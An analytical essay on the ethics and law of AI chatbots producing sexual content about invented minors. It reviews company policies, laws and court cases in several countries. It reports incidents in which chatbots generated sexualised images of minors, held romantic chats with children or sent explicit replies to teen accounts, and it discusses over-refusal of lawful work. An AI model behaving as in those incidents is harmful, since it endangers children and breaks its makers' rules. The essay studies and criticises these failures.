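In 2009 the philosopher Morgan Luck asked why people who object to simulated child abuse in video games accept simulated murder. Players usually defend virtual murder by pointing out that nobody dies. Nobody is abused when a player directs a character to molest a virtual child, yet most people think that is wrong. Montefiore and Formosa state the dilemma as three claims:

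1. Virtual murder is morally permissible.
2. Virtual child molestation is morally impermissible.
3. Gamers can't identify a relevant moral difference between them.

One can resolve the dilemma by finding a moral difference between virtual murder and virtual child molestation, or dissolve it by rejecting one of the first two claims. Christopher Bartel tried to resolve it in 2012 by arguing that virtual murder isn't murder, but that a virtual depiction of child molestation is real child pornography, which is wrong. Critics replied that such a depiction may lack what makes child pornography wrong, the abuse of a real child. Bartel's defenders can answer that the sexual pleasure is real even though the child isn't, but they have to explain why that pleasure is wrong.

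*Splintering the gamer's dilemma* attributes the difference to people's tendency to assume that someone who simulates child abuse has immoral motives, which they don't assume about someone who kills characters in a game. Luck later argued that some wrongs are too grave for anyone to treat lightly, even in a game, and that child molestation is one of them while murder is not. This matches what many people feel, but he doesn't settle on what makes molestation graver in the relevant sense, and the law generally treats murder as the worse crime.

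Coghlan and Cox, in *Between death and suffering*, look for differences in what players imagine and feel. According to Montefiore and Luck's *The repugnant resolution*, Coghlan and Cox think self-repugnance is a fitting response to committing virtual child molestation but not virtual murder. If it is fitting because virtual molestation is wrong, they are assuming what they set out to show.

Other papers try to dissolve the dilemma. *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* argues that virtual murder is wrong as well. This view is consistent, but it implies that a large share of popular games involve wrongdoing. Ali (2015), in *A new solution to the gamer's dilemma*, argues that either act can be permissible or wrong, depending largely on how the game presents it.

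Montefiore and Formosa support this with an imaginary game set in the Middle Ages. A prince must either consummate an arranged marriage with a 14-year-old, which happens off screen, or torture her to death in a long and graphic scene. They expect many people to find the murder worse. The judgement would probably reverse if the murder happened off screen and the other act were shown in detail. They conclude that the dilemma survives only in a narrower range of cases, and suggest that the remaining unease may reflect taste or storytelling convention rather than morality. *Has Montefiore and Formosa resisted the Gamer's Dilemma?* (2023) questions whether this is the most likely explanation when the cases are varied.

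The most promising difference is the content's purpose. People rarely play shooting games to satisfy a desire to kill, whereas sexualised content exists to arouse. This would explain why an off-screen event in a story troubles people less than a detailed sexual scene, and why a murder simulator made for people who long to kill would seem sinister. The difference gives a company a principled reason to permit stories about murder and refuse sexual scenes with children, although showing that the arousal is wrong still requires an argument about degradation, character or social meaning. A company that relies on this reason should also consider its rules on simulated rape of adults, because Montefiore and Formosa suggest that the same unease extends to sexual violence generally.

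### Danaher's argument about childlike robots

In his earlier article, Danaher asked whether the law should ban sex robots that look and act like children, assuming that the robots can't suffer and that using them makes no difference to how anyone treats real children. His argument has two premises:

1. The criminal law may properly regulate some wrongful conduct even if it has no harmful effects on others.
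2. Sexual acts with childlike robots are wrongful conduct of that kind.

It follows that the law may regulate such acts, though other considerations could outweigh this. Danaher calls the argument tentative and sympathizes strongly with the liberal theories that reject the first premise. He supports that premise with arguments from two philosophers, without defending them in full. Steven Wall argues that the law may protect people's moral character because a good life requires self-respect, which depends on character. Antony Duff argues that the law may punish "public wrongs", meaning immoral conduct that calls for a collective response and deserves public condemnation. His examples include some extreme pornography and hate speech.

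For the second premise, Danaher argues that a person who enjoys such acts either wants to abuse real children or is insensitive to what the acts mean. Gert Gooskens had argued that people who act through an image do so only "as if" they meant it, so moral terms don't apply to them. Danaher replies that someone who uses a robot touches it without an image or a character in between. He also cites an experiment in which people found it very hard to smash a fake baby's head against a table, despite knowing it was fake. He infers that anyone who enjoys abusing a childlike robot must either lack this aversion or have suppressed it. The inference is open to doubt, because surgeons also learn to suppress an aversion to cutting people and are not worse people for it.

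Text role-play with a chatbot involves no physical contact, and the user often acts through a persona. In his answer to Gooskens, Danaher accepts that this kind of distance makes it harder to infer anything about a person's real character. By his own reasoning, then, the case against a written scene is weaker than the case against a robot.

Danaher's conclusion also depends on consequences. He would drop the case for a ban if childlike robots reduced the abuse of real children, but not if the evidence stayed unclear. In 2014 the roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that such robots might help people with paedophilia much as methadone helps heroin users. Danaher concluded in his 2019 article that researchers probably have no reasonable prospect of testing this idea successfully. He therefore recommended extreme caution, even though he generally favours experimenting with new technology when its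 effects are uncertain.

Chatterjee proposes a narrower law on dolls and robots. She finds it hard to justify restricting purely fantasy creations as broadly as others, and would exempt ones that people make themselves solely for private use. A similar rule for text would resemble the exception for private writing in *Sharpe*, and would fit chatbot scenes just as badly.

Danaher also suggests that a ban could target manufacturers and suppliers instead of users, because enforcing it against users might require surveillance of their homes. Police would likewise have to read private conversations to find people who role-play these scenes with chatbots, whereas a rule for providers could control what their models produce. Someone who accepts Wall's or Duff's theory could use Danaher's argument to support such a rule in criminal law. Even without either theory, his second premise could be used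 to criticise a company that sells these scenes, and the company could refuse to produce them for that reason.

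## The rules that now apply to chatbots and their makers

Chatbot makers have mostly acted before any ban of the kind Danaher suggested for robots. OpenAI and Anthropic have written their own rules against sexual content about minors, including in fiction. Most of the new chatbot laws aim instead to protect children who use chatbots.

These two problems need different rules. A companion chatbot that makes sexual advances to a 14-year-old user may hurt a real child, whereas no child takes part when an adult asks a chatbot to play a 14-year-old. Shutting out users under 18 protects the teenager but doesn't stop an adult from requesting an underage character, and a ban on only underage characters would still let a chatbot playing an adult make advances to the teenager.

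### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits sexual content involving minors "whether fictional or real". The version of 27 October 2025 puts this ban at the "root" level, so no developer or user can switch it off. The rule against erotica is one level lower, where OpenAI can vary it by product or age group. The company said it was exploring ways to let adults generate erotica.

The exceptions for minors are narrow. A model may discuss the subject for educational purposes and may refer to rape or abuse in a personal account of harm, but it must stay factual and avoid graphic detail. In the document's example, a user requests a story about sex between a school pupil and a teacher. The model should refuse, but it can offer a story about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences, without sexual detail.

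OpenAI therefore permits fiction about abuse but not fiction that describes it sexually, whatever the writer's purpose. Yvan Godbout's horror novel condemns the assault it describes, yet a model that followed these rules probably couldn't help write that passage. Under the same document, an artistic context can justify erotica or gore involving adults, but the ban on sexual content involving minors has no artistic exception. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

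Separate rules apply to users. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) lists "underaged sexual or violent roleplay" among the prohibited uses. Software screens conversations, and trained staff review those it flags. The company has caught and banned users who asked for stories that put minors in sexual situations, and others who uploaded real abuse material as part of a role-play.

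OpenAI is less clear about whom it reports to NCMEC. For fictional stories and role-play, it says it reports an account when "apparent CSAM is involved". Elsewhere in the same post, it says it reports anyone who tries to generate CSAM or "child sexual exploitation material", but doesn't explain whether the second term includes text. A user who writes only fiction can expect to lose their account, but can't tell from the post whether OpenAI will also report them.

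### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to sexualise minors, "including in fictional settings or via roleplay with the model". It defines a minor as anyone under 18, in every country. Because the policy also bans erotic chats and depictions of sex acts between adults, the clause on minors matters most for content that sexualises a child without being explicit.

Claude's constitution makes generating CSAM one of seven "hard constraints", which no instruction or argument can unlock. Anthropic accepts that an absolute rule will sometimes give the wrong answer because it considers reliability more important. The hard constraints are for flagrant cases, where Claude would knowingly be producing prohibited material or thinks it quite likely that it would be. In less certain cases, Claude has to use judgement, weighing the value of creative work on themes such as sexual abuse against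 the risk that someone is using fiction as a shield.

The hard constraint doesn't specify whether CSAM includes writing, but another passage by Askell and Carlsmith addresses text. In their example, a business tells Claude it may write sexual material about minors because the company needs the text to train software that detects CSAM. Claude should refuse even though the reason seems legitimate. The example is demanding because better detection would protect children, but a model can't check what the business will do with the text.

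Anthropic says it will report to the authorities any CSAM, activity that helps someone produce or spread it, and situations in which a minor may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse or exploitation. In an earlier version of its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic promised to report, where appropriate, "any content that exploits or abuses minors". The newer wording makes it easier to separate a fictional scene from a message suggesting that the user has access to a real child, and only the message clearly calls for a report.

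Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* explains that US law requires American platforms to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they have actual knowledge of it. Federal child pornography law covers only visual depictions, so a written scene about an invented minor doesn't appear to trigger that duty by itself. A company can still report such scenes voluntarily, but reporting every one will give investigators more material to sort through without identifying a child to protect.

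Both companies also expect help from the businesses that build on their models. Anthropic makes developers responsible for safeguards in their own products. OpenAI notifies a developer whose users try to generate abuse material and lets the developer ban those users. OpenAI bans developers who persistently fail to act.

### Other companies and role-play services

Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 prohibits content that relates to child sexual abuse or exploitation, with possible exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. Google could apply this prohibition to a role-play scene, but users have to infer that because the policy doesn't mention fiction.

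Meta is more explicit in its rules for what people post on its platforms. They cover "non-real depictions with a human likeness", such as art, AI-generated content, fictional characters and dolls. The phrase "human likeness" suits pictures better than text, and a rule about posts doesn't necessarily apply to what Meta's own chatbot writes in a private conversation.

xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, in an older version, listed "the sexualization or exploitation of children" as an example of illegal activity that users must avoid. That placement leaves a gap. If the rule prohibits sexualising children only where doing so is illegal, its effect on written fiction depends on the user's country. If it prohibits all sexualisation of children, it goes further than the law in many places. The company has since been renamed, and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in effect since 14 August, says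 it aims to maximise users' control while keeping their use lawful, responsible and safe.

Services built for role-play have had to be more specific about characters. Character.AI's guidelines, which ConductAtlas archived in May as *Character.ai Community Guidelines* (2026), list sexual content and child safety together under prohibited content. JanitorAI's *Characters & Personas* prohibits creating or role-playing an underage persona "under all circumstances". It also covers underage characters in the background, characters coded as minors, and themes of age regression or age-play. The policy would therefore cover an adult character who pretends to be a toddler, like the one in Mastrosa's novel, whatever age the user gave her.

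A 2024 copy of AI Dungeon's *Community Guidelines* prohibits users from publishing mature content involving anyone under 18, "fictional or otherwise". The rule concerns publishing, and German law also treats sharing such fiction more severely than keeping it. The comparison is imperfect because even a private AI Dungeon story uses the service's model, whereas a person writing alone needs no help from a company.

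### Where the companies' rules failed

In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal guidelines for Meta's chatbots. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the report, the guidelines suggested that a chatbot could hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and comment on their attractiveness. Reuters reported that they ruled out describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta told Fortune that the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. The removal implies that the examples had been in the document, so the dispute seems to be about whether they reflected Meta's policy.

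Those guidelines were about children using a chatbot. In September 2025 Business Insider described a revised set, written for contractors who assess Meta's chatbots, that ruled out romantic role-play both when the user is a minor and when a user asks the chatbot to play one. Instructions like these matter more than a public policy because staff use them to judge individual replies.

At the start of January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok generated images of minors in minimal clothing and published them on the social network X. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) notes that this apparently broke the company's own policy. X later took down some of the images. Because these were pictures on a public network, the danger to recognisable children was much greater than in a private written scene.

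NCOSE's *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots*, a statement from an American group that campaigns against pornography, describes a test in which a sexualised xAI chatbot told an adult it was a child. The claim is specific and serious, but one test by a campaign group can't show how often this happens or how much the tester steered the conversation.

In a March 2025 report, the network analysis firm Graphika examined five services that host chatbot characters, along with related Reddit communities and X accounts. It counted more than 10,000 characters active at the end of January that were labelled as sexualised minors or as offering role-play with such characters. One service hosted most of them.

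The count shows that people were making these characters in large numbers, but it doesn't measure how many people used them. One person can make dozens of characters in an afternoon, and many may have had no users. The method relied on labels, so it missed characters whose makers described them less openly and may have included some that the underlying model refused to play. The services could easily have found the labeled characters by searching for the same words, and removed them without reading anyone's conversations.

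### Children as users

Most of Character.AI's legal trouble has involved young users. In 2024 a Florida mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its characters, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so an appeals court won't rule on that point in this case.

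Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month, alleging that it endangered children by exposing them to sexual content and encouraging self-harm. The suit relies largely on consumer protection law. Its allegations concern what the service did to its users, so a win for Kentucky would not establish that a company breaks the law when its chatbot plays a minor for an adult.

By then Character.AI had changed its service. According to Australia's eSafety Commissioner, users under 18 have been unable to hold open-ended conversations with its characters since 25 November 2025, though they can still make videos and stories. OpenAI lets teenagers chat but has written separate principles for them, and it commits to putting their safety first even when this conflicts with other goals.

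Age settings don't always work. Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that rates media for families, reported that Grok's companions for teenagers became less safe over long use. Some eventually sent explicit replies to teen accounts in the voices of adult companions.

Several governments have written rules for services of this kind:

| Rule | In force | Who is protected | What it requires on sexual content |
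|---|---|---|---|
| New York's law on AI companions | November 2025 | All users | Nothing specific; it concerns suicide risk and reminders that the companion is not human |
| California's Senate Bill 243 | January 2026 | Users the company knows are minors | Reasonable measures against explicit images and against telling a child to engage in sexual conduct |
| Australia's codes on age-restricted material | March 2026 | Users under 18 | Age checks where a companion can produce sexual conversation |
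| Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | January 2026 | Not limited to any group of users | No system intended for sexual text conversation while imitating a child |

The New York, California and Australian codes in the table don't address an adult who asks for an underage character, but another Australian rule might. Since December 2024, an industry standard has required services at high risk of generating the most serious prohibited material to take steps against it. Under Australia's classification rules, that material includes offensive descriptions of a person who appears to be under 18, so the duty can cover text and invented characters, and it doesn't depend on the user's age.

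### The Texas rule on imitating a child

The Texas Act comes closest to addressing sexual role-play with invented minors. It forbids intentionally developing or distributing an AI system that holds text conversations simulating or describing sexual conduct while imitating a child under 18.

This rule applies only to suppliers, so users commit no offence under it. It carries civil penalties, not prison. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, and the company first gets 60 days to correct the violation.

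Intent is likely to be the main difficulty. A company that creates a sexual companion and makes it 15 years old has plainly intended the result. Intent is harder to show when a determined user steers a general chatbot into the same role, especially if the company trained it to refuse. A company falls between these cases if it lets users create characters, knows that many are sexualised minors and leaves them in place. The attorney general could argue that the company intends to distribute what it knowingly keeps available, but knowing about something isn't always the same as intending it.

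The Act may also conflict with the First Amendment because it applies even to conversations that aren't obscene. Under the Supreme Court's 2002 decision, sexual speech about an invented minor is generally protected unless it is obscene. Texas could reply that it is regulating a product, and the Florida judge's reluctance to call a chatbot's output speech lends that argument some support. But the argument is weaker than it sounds, because the law identifies the prohibited product by the content of its output.

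### The UK offence on image generators

Under the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it will be an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a thing for creating "CSA images". A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the offence can cover a hosted website as well as a file on a laptop. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026.

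In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a CSA image is an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child, or a prohibited image under section 62 of the 2009 Act, so the definition includes drawings of invented minors. Scotland's version excludes drawings. None of the versions covers text, so someone who adapts a language model to write sexual scenes about children doesn't commit this offence unless the model also helps to create images.

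A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that the offence was introduced because offenders were training ordinary image models further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, then selling the results. The Internet Watch Foundation found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. This is strong evidence for an offence covering such tools. Nearly all of it concerns real children, but the Act also covers tools for making images of invented ones.

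The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The Act has no general exemption for them, so this assurance depends on the words "made or adapted for use". A general image model that someone could misuse was presumably not made to create abuse images, whereas a version that an offender has trained on such images was adapted to do so.

Someone accused of possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they prove they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. This defence doesn't cover making or adapting one. The Act also protects companies that only store a user's files, as long as they didn't know the files included such a generator and promptly remove it once they find out. A site that hosts thousands of downloadable models can rely on this protection until someone tells it what a particular model does.

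OpenAI says it can't lawfully test its models with CSAM in the United States, even simulated material, which makes it harder to check that its safeguards work. The Act addresses this problem in the UK by allowing the government to let chosen organisations possess prohibited generators for testing. Companies have more freedom to test for written scenes, because only obscenity law might apply to them.

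### Bringing more chatbots under UK regulation

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires many internet services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, but it covers only some chatbots. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on closing this gap, using a power from the Crime and Policing Act.

According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the existing Act covers a chatbot that searches the internet or lets users share content, but not one that only generates its own replies and offers no way to share them. This is why Ofcom could investigate X over sexualised images from Grok but not the standalone Grok service in the same way. A private role-play service may be outside the Act for the same reason, even if it produces worse material.

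The consultation is about which services the new duties should apply to and what those services should have to do. It covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. It closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Companies that breach their duties could then face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

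These duties will apply to illegal content, so they won't by themselves make any new kind of story unlawful. They could still cover written role-play, because the Online Safety Act's list of child sexual abuse offences includes publishing obscene material that corrupts people by encouraging them to commit certain sexual offences against children. A scene that presents abuse as desirable might qualify, while one that merely includes a sexual description of an invented minor might not. A company would have to make that judgement about text it generates automatically for one reader at a time.

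A separate UK plan from June 2026 concerns under-18s and sexual role-play. It belongs with the rules that protect young users, because even a perfect age check would leave open what an adult may ask a chatbot to write.

### When a provider commits a crime

A company usually isn't criminally liable just because its model produced something unlawful. Prosecutors generally have to prove knowledge or intent, and a company's knowledge normally comes from the people who run it. The risk therefore depends heavily on what those people learned and what they did next.

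In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act often protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it gives chatbot companies little protection for this material. It doesn't apply to federal criminal law, including the laws on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children. It also covers only information that someone else provided, and a chatbot's reply is at least partly the company's own product.

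To convict a company over an obscene text, prosecutors would have to show that it knew the nature of what it was sending, but not that it knew a jury would find the text obscene. This would be very hard if a user had got past safeguards and nobody at the company had seen the exchange. It would be easier if staff had read complaints about the same character for months and left it running. The case would be strongest against a company that designed or advertised sexual characters as minors. Thomas Arthur's conviction over other people's stories shows that someone who runs a business selling obscene text can be guilty without having written it. But Arthur sold finished stories that a jury could read, whereas prosecutors of a chatbot company would need particular conversations, since the character's description might not be obscene by itself.

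Images carry more risk because they can fall under the laws on child abuse material as well as obscenity, and *Stanley* doesn't protect a company that supplies them. In the UK, a provider whose service was made or adapted to create CSA images could commit the new generator offence. A director or manager who consented to or connived in the offence would also be guilty. The offence covers conduct abroad by UK nationals and companies formed under UK law. A foreign company would be harder to prosecute for what it does entirely overseas.

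The same Act makes it an offence to run or help run an online service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse. According to the factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a provider without that knowledge or intention is not criminally responsible when others misuse its service. The main legal risk in England for a text-only chatbot therefore remains the Obscene Publications Act.

One company may train the model while another writes the character's instructions and sells the service, and sometimes a user creates the character. A business that wrote an underage sexual persona is much easier to blame than the developer of a general model, because the business chose what the character would be. The developer becomes easier to blame if it learns what the business is doing and keeps supplying the model. The developer of a downloadable model may never learn of such use, and it can't withdraw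 a copy that someone runs at home.

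## What a company should take from the criminal law

A company whose chatbot refuses to write sexual scenes with invented minors has little reason to fear prosecution over them, but it will often refuse text that its user could lawfully keep. To base its rule on the criminal law, the company could permit whatever the law permits, follow the strictest law in force anywhere, or adopt the reasons behind these laws without their categories, such as "image" or "possession".

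### Permitting whatever is lawful

The case for this approach has three premises:

1. Legislatures and courts have already decided which expression is harmful enough to ban, and they answer to the public in ways that a company doesn't.
2. A few companies supply the models that many people now write with, so their refusals can restrict expression much as a ban would.
3. A company with that much influence shouldn't refuse an adult something lawful merely because it disapproves.

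It follows that a model should write any scene the law allows.

Critics of private rules stricter than the law tend to base their argument on the companies' influence. In *AI chatbots refuse to produce ‘controversial’ output* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2024), two researchers from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, reported that the major chatbots' use policies fell short of United Nations standards. According to Jotup's repost of the article, they think AI companies should adopt a culture of free speech even where no law requires it. They also point out that people rarely see hateful output from a chatbot unless they ask for it, whereas social media distribute such content to others. A private role-play scene is likewise rarely seen by anyone who didn't ask for it.

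*That Violates My Policies*, a later report from the think tank The Future of Free Speech, assessed the laws of six jurisdictions, including China, and the practices of eight AI companies against international human rights law. China's inclusion shows a weakness in the first premise, because national law can be a poor guide to what people should be free to write. Even critics of the companies therefore need a standard other than local law.

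Free speech rights also limit governments, not companies, as the libertarian magazine Reason notes in an article about politicians who accuse AI firms of censorship. The First Amendment applies when a court makes a company pay for something its chatbot wrote, because the state is acting, according to MTSU's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI*. A chatbot's refusal to write a scene involves no state action. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that AI output should be treated as protected speech, but even if that is right, it only limits what the government may ban and doesn't oblige anyone to produce the output.

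American constitutional law may protect a company's refusal to write a lawful scene. Mei (2026) describes how the Supreme Court has come to treat content moderation as editorial judgement, so a law that compels or forbids it presumptively violates the Free Speech Clause. A statute that required chatbots to write every lawful scene would probably fail for that reason. Mei thinks the doctrine has become disconnected from the First Amendment's democratic purposes and wants one that takes account of concentrated power over communication. That criticism is reasonable, and it shows that a company can misuse a legal right to refuse.

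The permissive approach also treats a right to keep something as a right to have a company produce and send it. *Anderegg* protected a man's possession of images at home but left the charges of producing and distributing them in place. The Canadian exception for private writing likewise protects people who create a work alone. A user whose chatbot refuses a scene loses only the company's help and can still write the scene in a notebook.

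Finally, the criminal law sets a high bar because a conviction can mean prison or years on an offenders' register. Legislators and judges therefore leave some conduct unpunished even though they think it is wrong. For example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2013) acquitted a man of supplying child pornography after he e-mailed another man a written account of sexually abusing a friend's three-year-old son. The court did so partly for the sake of legal certainty. The offence covered only real or realistic events, and the judges could see no general way to decide when a text is realistic, so guilt would have depended on an overall impression. This uncertainty is a good reason not to imprison someone, but it doesn't suggest that a company should help to write such an account.

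In the United States, material in this gap is called "lawful but awful" speech. Stanford CIS, an internet law research centre, describes the category as particularly wide there because the First Amendment protects a lot of speech that most people find unacceptable.

A refusal harms the user much less than a conviction does, but a company's other responses can do more harm. A user whose account is closed may lose years of unrelated work, and a report to the authorities can lead to a police search. A company therefore needs better evidence to ban a user than to decline a request, and better evidence still to report one.

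The permissive approach correctly requires a company to have a reason for refusing lawful requests, but it doesn't provide a workable rule. The company would have to choose which jurisdiction's law to apply, and under American law its model would have to predict whether a jury would find an unfinished conversation obscene.

### Following the strictest law anywhere

A single strict rule is attractive to a company with users in many countries because the company can train and test one model and doesn't have to find out where each user is. Researchers at The Future of Free Speech acknowledge that companies with a global audience may want to avoid content that offends people in any region.

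The legal risk can also cross borders. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) had prosecutors and legal scholars separately apply German law to hypothetical cases in which a user generates realistic abuse images. A company can't be convicted under German criminal law, but they concluded that the individuals responsible for a model could be guilty of aiding the user. German authorities might be able to prosecute those individuals even if everything happened abroad and no German was involved.

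The same study found that terms of use forbidding such images do not protect those individuals. A prosecutor might use the terms as evidence that the individuals foresaw the risk and accepted it. Effective safeguards help much more, but a hosted service has to keep them up to date because the law would judge them afresh at each request. The analysis doesn't cover text, but a company whose chatbot produces both text and pictures has good reason to apply one strict rule to both.

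Companies also have reason to worry about text in New South Wales, where the definition of child abuse material includes written descriptions. Since 2022, a person who administers a digital platform, intending or knowing that someone else uses it to deal with such material, can be imprisoned for up to 14 years, according to Public Defenders NSW's *Statutory Provisions for Child Pornography / Child Abuse Offences*. Administrators have a defence if they took reasonable steps to prevent this, and a chatbot's refusals would presumably help to show that they did.

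No single law is the strictest in every respect. Canada sets the age limit at 18 but allows a defence for art and education. New South Wales covers characters who are only implied to be children, but its age limit is 16 and its courts must consider a work's merit. A cautious company might write a rule stricter than either law by combining Canada's age limit with the New South Wales wording and leaving out the protections for serious work, since a model can't easily judge whether those apply.

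Serious writing would suffer most if a company refused everything that carried legal risk. The New South Wales definition, in AustLII's *Crimes Act 1900*, also covers a child as a victim of torture, cruelty or physical abuse, even if nothing in the description is sexual. A survivor's account of childhood beatings therefore falls within its subject matter, and a novel about a 15-year-old's first relationship might too. So could a sex education leaflet, because the definition includes descriptions of a child's private parts. A court would almost certainly find that reasonable people aren't offended by these works, and it would consider the leaflet's medical or scientific character. The company would refuse them without considering either point.

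Companies that are uncertain about the law may well refuse too much. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from an American technology think tank, warns that vague duties to protect young users may lead services to overcorrect, which could make it harder for minors, and potentially all users, to get helpful information about sexuality, mental health and eating disorders. That prediction concerns different laws, but a company following the strictest law would have the same incentive to refuse borderline requests.

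The principle of applying the strictest law would also be hard to confine to this subject. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested whether models would write flyers and poems criticising governments. Its paper *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* suggests that applications built on many of the major models could be inadvertently spreading some governments' restrictions to other countries. A company that applied the strictest law to every topic would spread such restrictions deliberately. It could limit the principle to sexual content about minors, but it would then need to explain why foreign law should decide that subject and not political criticism, and any good explanation would have to refer to the reasons for the laws.

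### Adopting the law's reasons

Most of the reasons for these laws concern pictures or real children, so they don't apply when a model writes text about an invented minor at one adult's request. The BGH's history of the German offence illustrates this. In 1993 Germany made it a crime to supply one other person with child pornography that showed a real event. The government wanted to exclude novels, drawings and cartoons because possessing them doesn't contribute to the abuse of children in front of a camera. In 1997 parliament added realistic depictions, mainly because digital images were becoming so convincing that prosecutors might not be able to prove an event was real. Neither reason applies to a chat transcript about an invented minor.

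The evidence on harm suggests that the law's concerns about grooming and police time are also weak for text. Public decency doesn't explain much either, because nobody comes across a private chat unwillingly.

The effect on the user is harder to assess. The German judges thought pictures probably tempt people attracted to children far more strongly than stories do, because a picture shows the abuse directly. They cited no research for this, and they were considering text that people only read. A user who plays one of the characters is more involved, so the difference between pictures and text may be smaller in role-play. But the effect of such scenes on users is untested, so a company can't base its rule on that effect.

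The objection that sexual fiction about minors treats children as objects for adult use applies in full to AI role-play. Three of the judges in the Canadian *Sharpe* case relied on it. In the Mastrosa case, the magistrate said that the author had "written a book that sexually objectifies children", according to 1News' *Sydney author penned 'offensive' child abuse novel, court finds* (2026). The objection holds even when nothing was filmed, there is no real victim and the audience is small. It is a doubtful basis for imprisoning someone over a private text, but a better one for a company's refusal, because the company would otherwise supply such scenes to anybody who asked.

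A company should also consider why these laws are limited. Courts have protected private possession because they don't want the state to police people's homes or thoughts. A company that shares this concern should be reluctant to read its users' conversations or report their fantasies. But respecting users' privacy doesn't require the company to help write those fantasies. Legislators and judges have also protected serious literature, and a company can do the same by allowing work about abuse. OpenAI's rule against sexual detail, even in a novel that condemns abuse, goes further than the objection about degrading children justifies. OpenAI might still defend the rule by showing that its models can't reliably tell such a novel from a request that uses one as a pretext.

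This approach leaves the age limit open, and the limits in the laws range from 14 to 18. The objection about degrading children grows weaker as the character's age approaches 18. A company can still defend a limit of 18 on practical grounds. Courts struggle to judge a character's apparent age even from a finished book, and a lower limit would require a model to distinguish a 15-year-old from a 17-year-old during a conversation.

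Companies could pick whichever reasons suit the rule they already wanted. Legislators have to defend their reasons in public, and judges have to write theirs down. A company should likewise publish the reason for its rule, so that users can see whether the rule goes further than the reason justifies. People who don't accept that fiction can degrade children will still disagree with the refusal, but they will know the reason for it.

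### A request for a scene with a 15-year-old

Suppose an adult asks a hosted chatbot, for arousal, for an explicit text scene between an adult character and an invented character stated to be 15. The chatbot refuses, so there is no scene to prosecute. The table shows how the law would probably treat the scene if the chatbot had written it, assuming the user and the company are both in the country or state concerned.

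| Law | Is the scene covered? | User who requests and keeps it | Company that writes and sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Only if it is obscene | May be guilty of knowingly receiving it online | May be guilty if it knew the nature of the text |
| England | Only if it tends to deprave and corrupt its likely readers | Probably commits no offence | May have published it to the user; untested |
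| Canada | Probably | May be guilty of possession; the exception for private writing fits badly | May be guilty of making and distributing it if it had the required knowledge |
| New South Wales | Probably | May be guilty of possession and perhaps production | May be guilty of dissemination if it had the required knowledge |
| Germany | Only if someone disseminates it or makes it available to the public | Commits no possession offence | Probably not guilty if a private reply isn't public; untested |

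Calvert notes in *Free Speech Tradeoffs and Roleplaying Chatbots* (2025) that adults in the United States have a constitutional right to view sexual content that is not obscene. An explicit scene with almost no story would have a weak claim to serious value, but a jury could find it obscene only if it also met the other two parts of the obscenity test.

Canada's definition covers descriptions of sexual activity only if the activity would be a crime, so the other character's age matters. Canadian law generally lets a 15-year-old consent to a partner less than five years older. A scene between two 15-year-olds might therefore fall outside the definition, but one between a 15-year-old and a 40-year-old would not. In Quebec, a defendant could also use the Godbout ruling to argue that this part of the law is invalid.

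New South Wales law is the clearest threat to both parties because the character is under 16 and the law covers written descriptions. Under the *Crimes Amendment (Child Pornography and Abuse Material) Act 2010*, disseminating includes sending material to one other person, and producing includes making it by any means. If the character were 17, the state offence wouldn't apply, but Australian federal law sets its age limit at 18, according to Mondaq.

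In Germany the character is too old for section 184b and falls under section 184c, which covers 14- to 17-year-olds. Eisele told the German parliament that fictional pornography such as novels comes only under the first paragraph of each section, which then dealt with dissemination. Parliament has since renumbered the provisions, but purely fictional text still appears to fall outside the possession offence. A prosecutor could argue that a chatbot open to everyone makes its scenes available to the public, though each user receives a different text in a private conversation.

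If the company permits whatever is lawful, its refusal is right in New South Wales and probably right in most of Canada. In the United States, whether it is right depends on a guess about what a jury would decide. In England, the user could probably keep the scene legally, but the company might commit a crime by sending it, so the company would have to decide whose conduct needs to be lawful. In Germany, the refusal is probably wrong.

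If the company follows the strictest law, it will be right to refuse the scene everywhere, but the only reason it can give a user in Munich is that the scene would be a crime in Sydney.

If a company adopts the law's reasons, it is also right to refuse in all five places, because the scene would present a child as an object of sexual interest. It gives users in Munich and Sydney the same explanation, which wouldn't change if either place amended its law. That explanation doesn't justify reporting the user, who hasn't identified a real child and, in some of these places, has asked for something they could lawfully keep.

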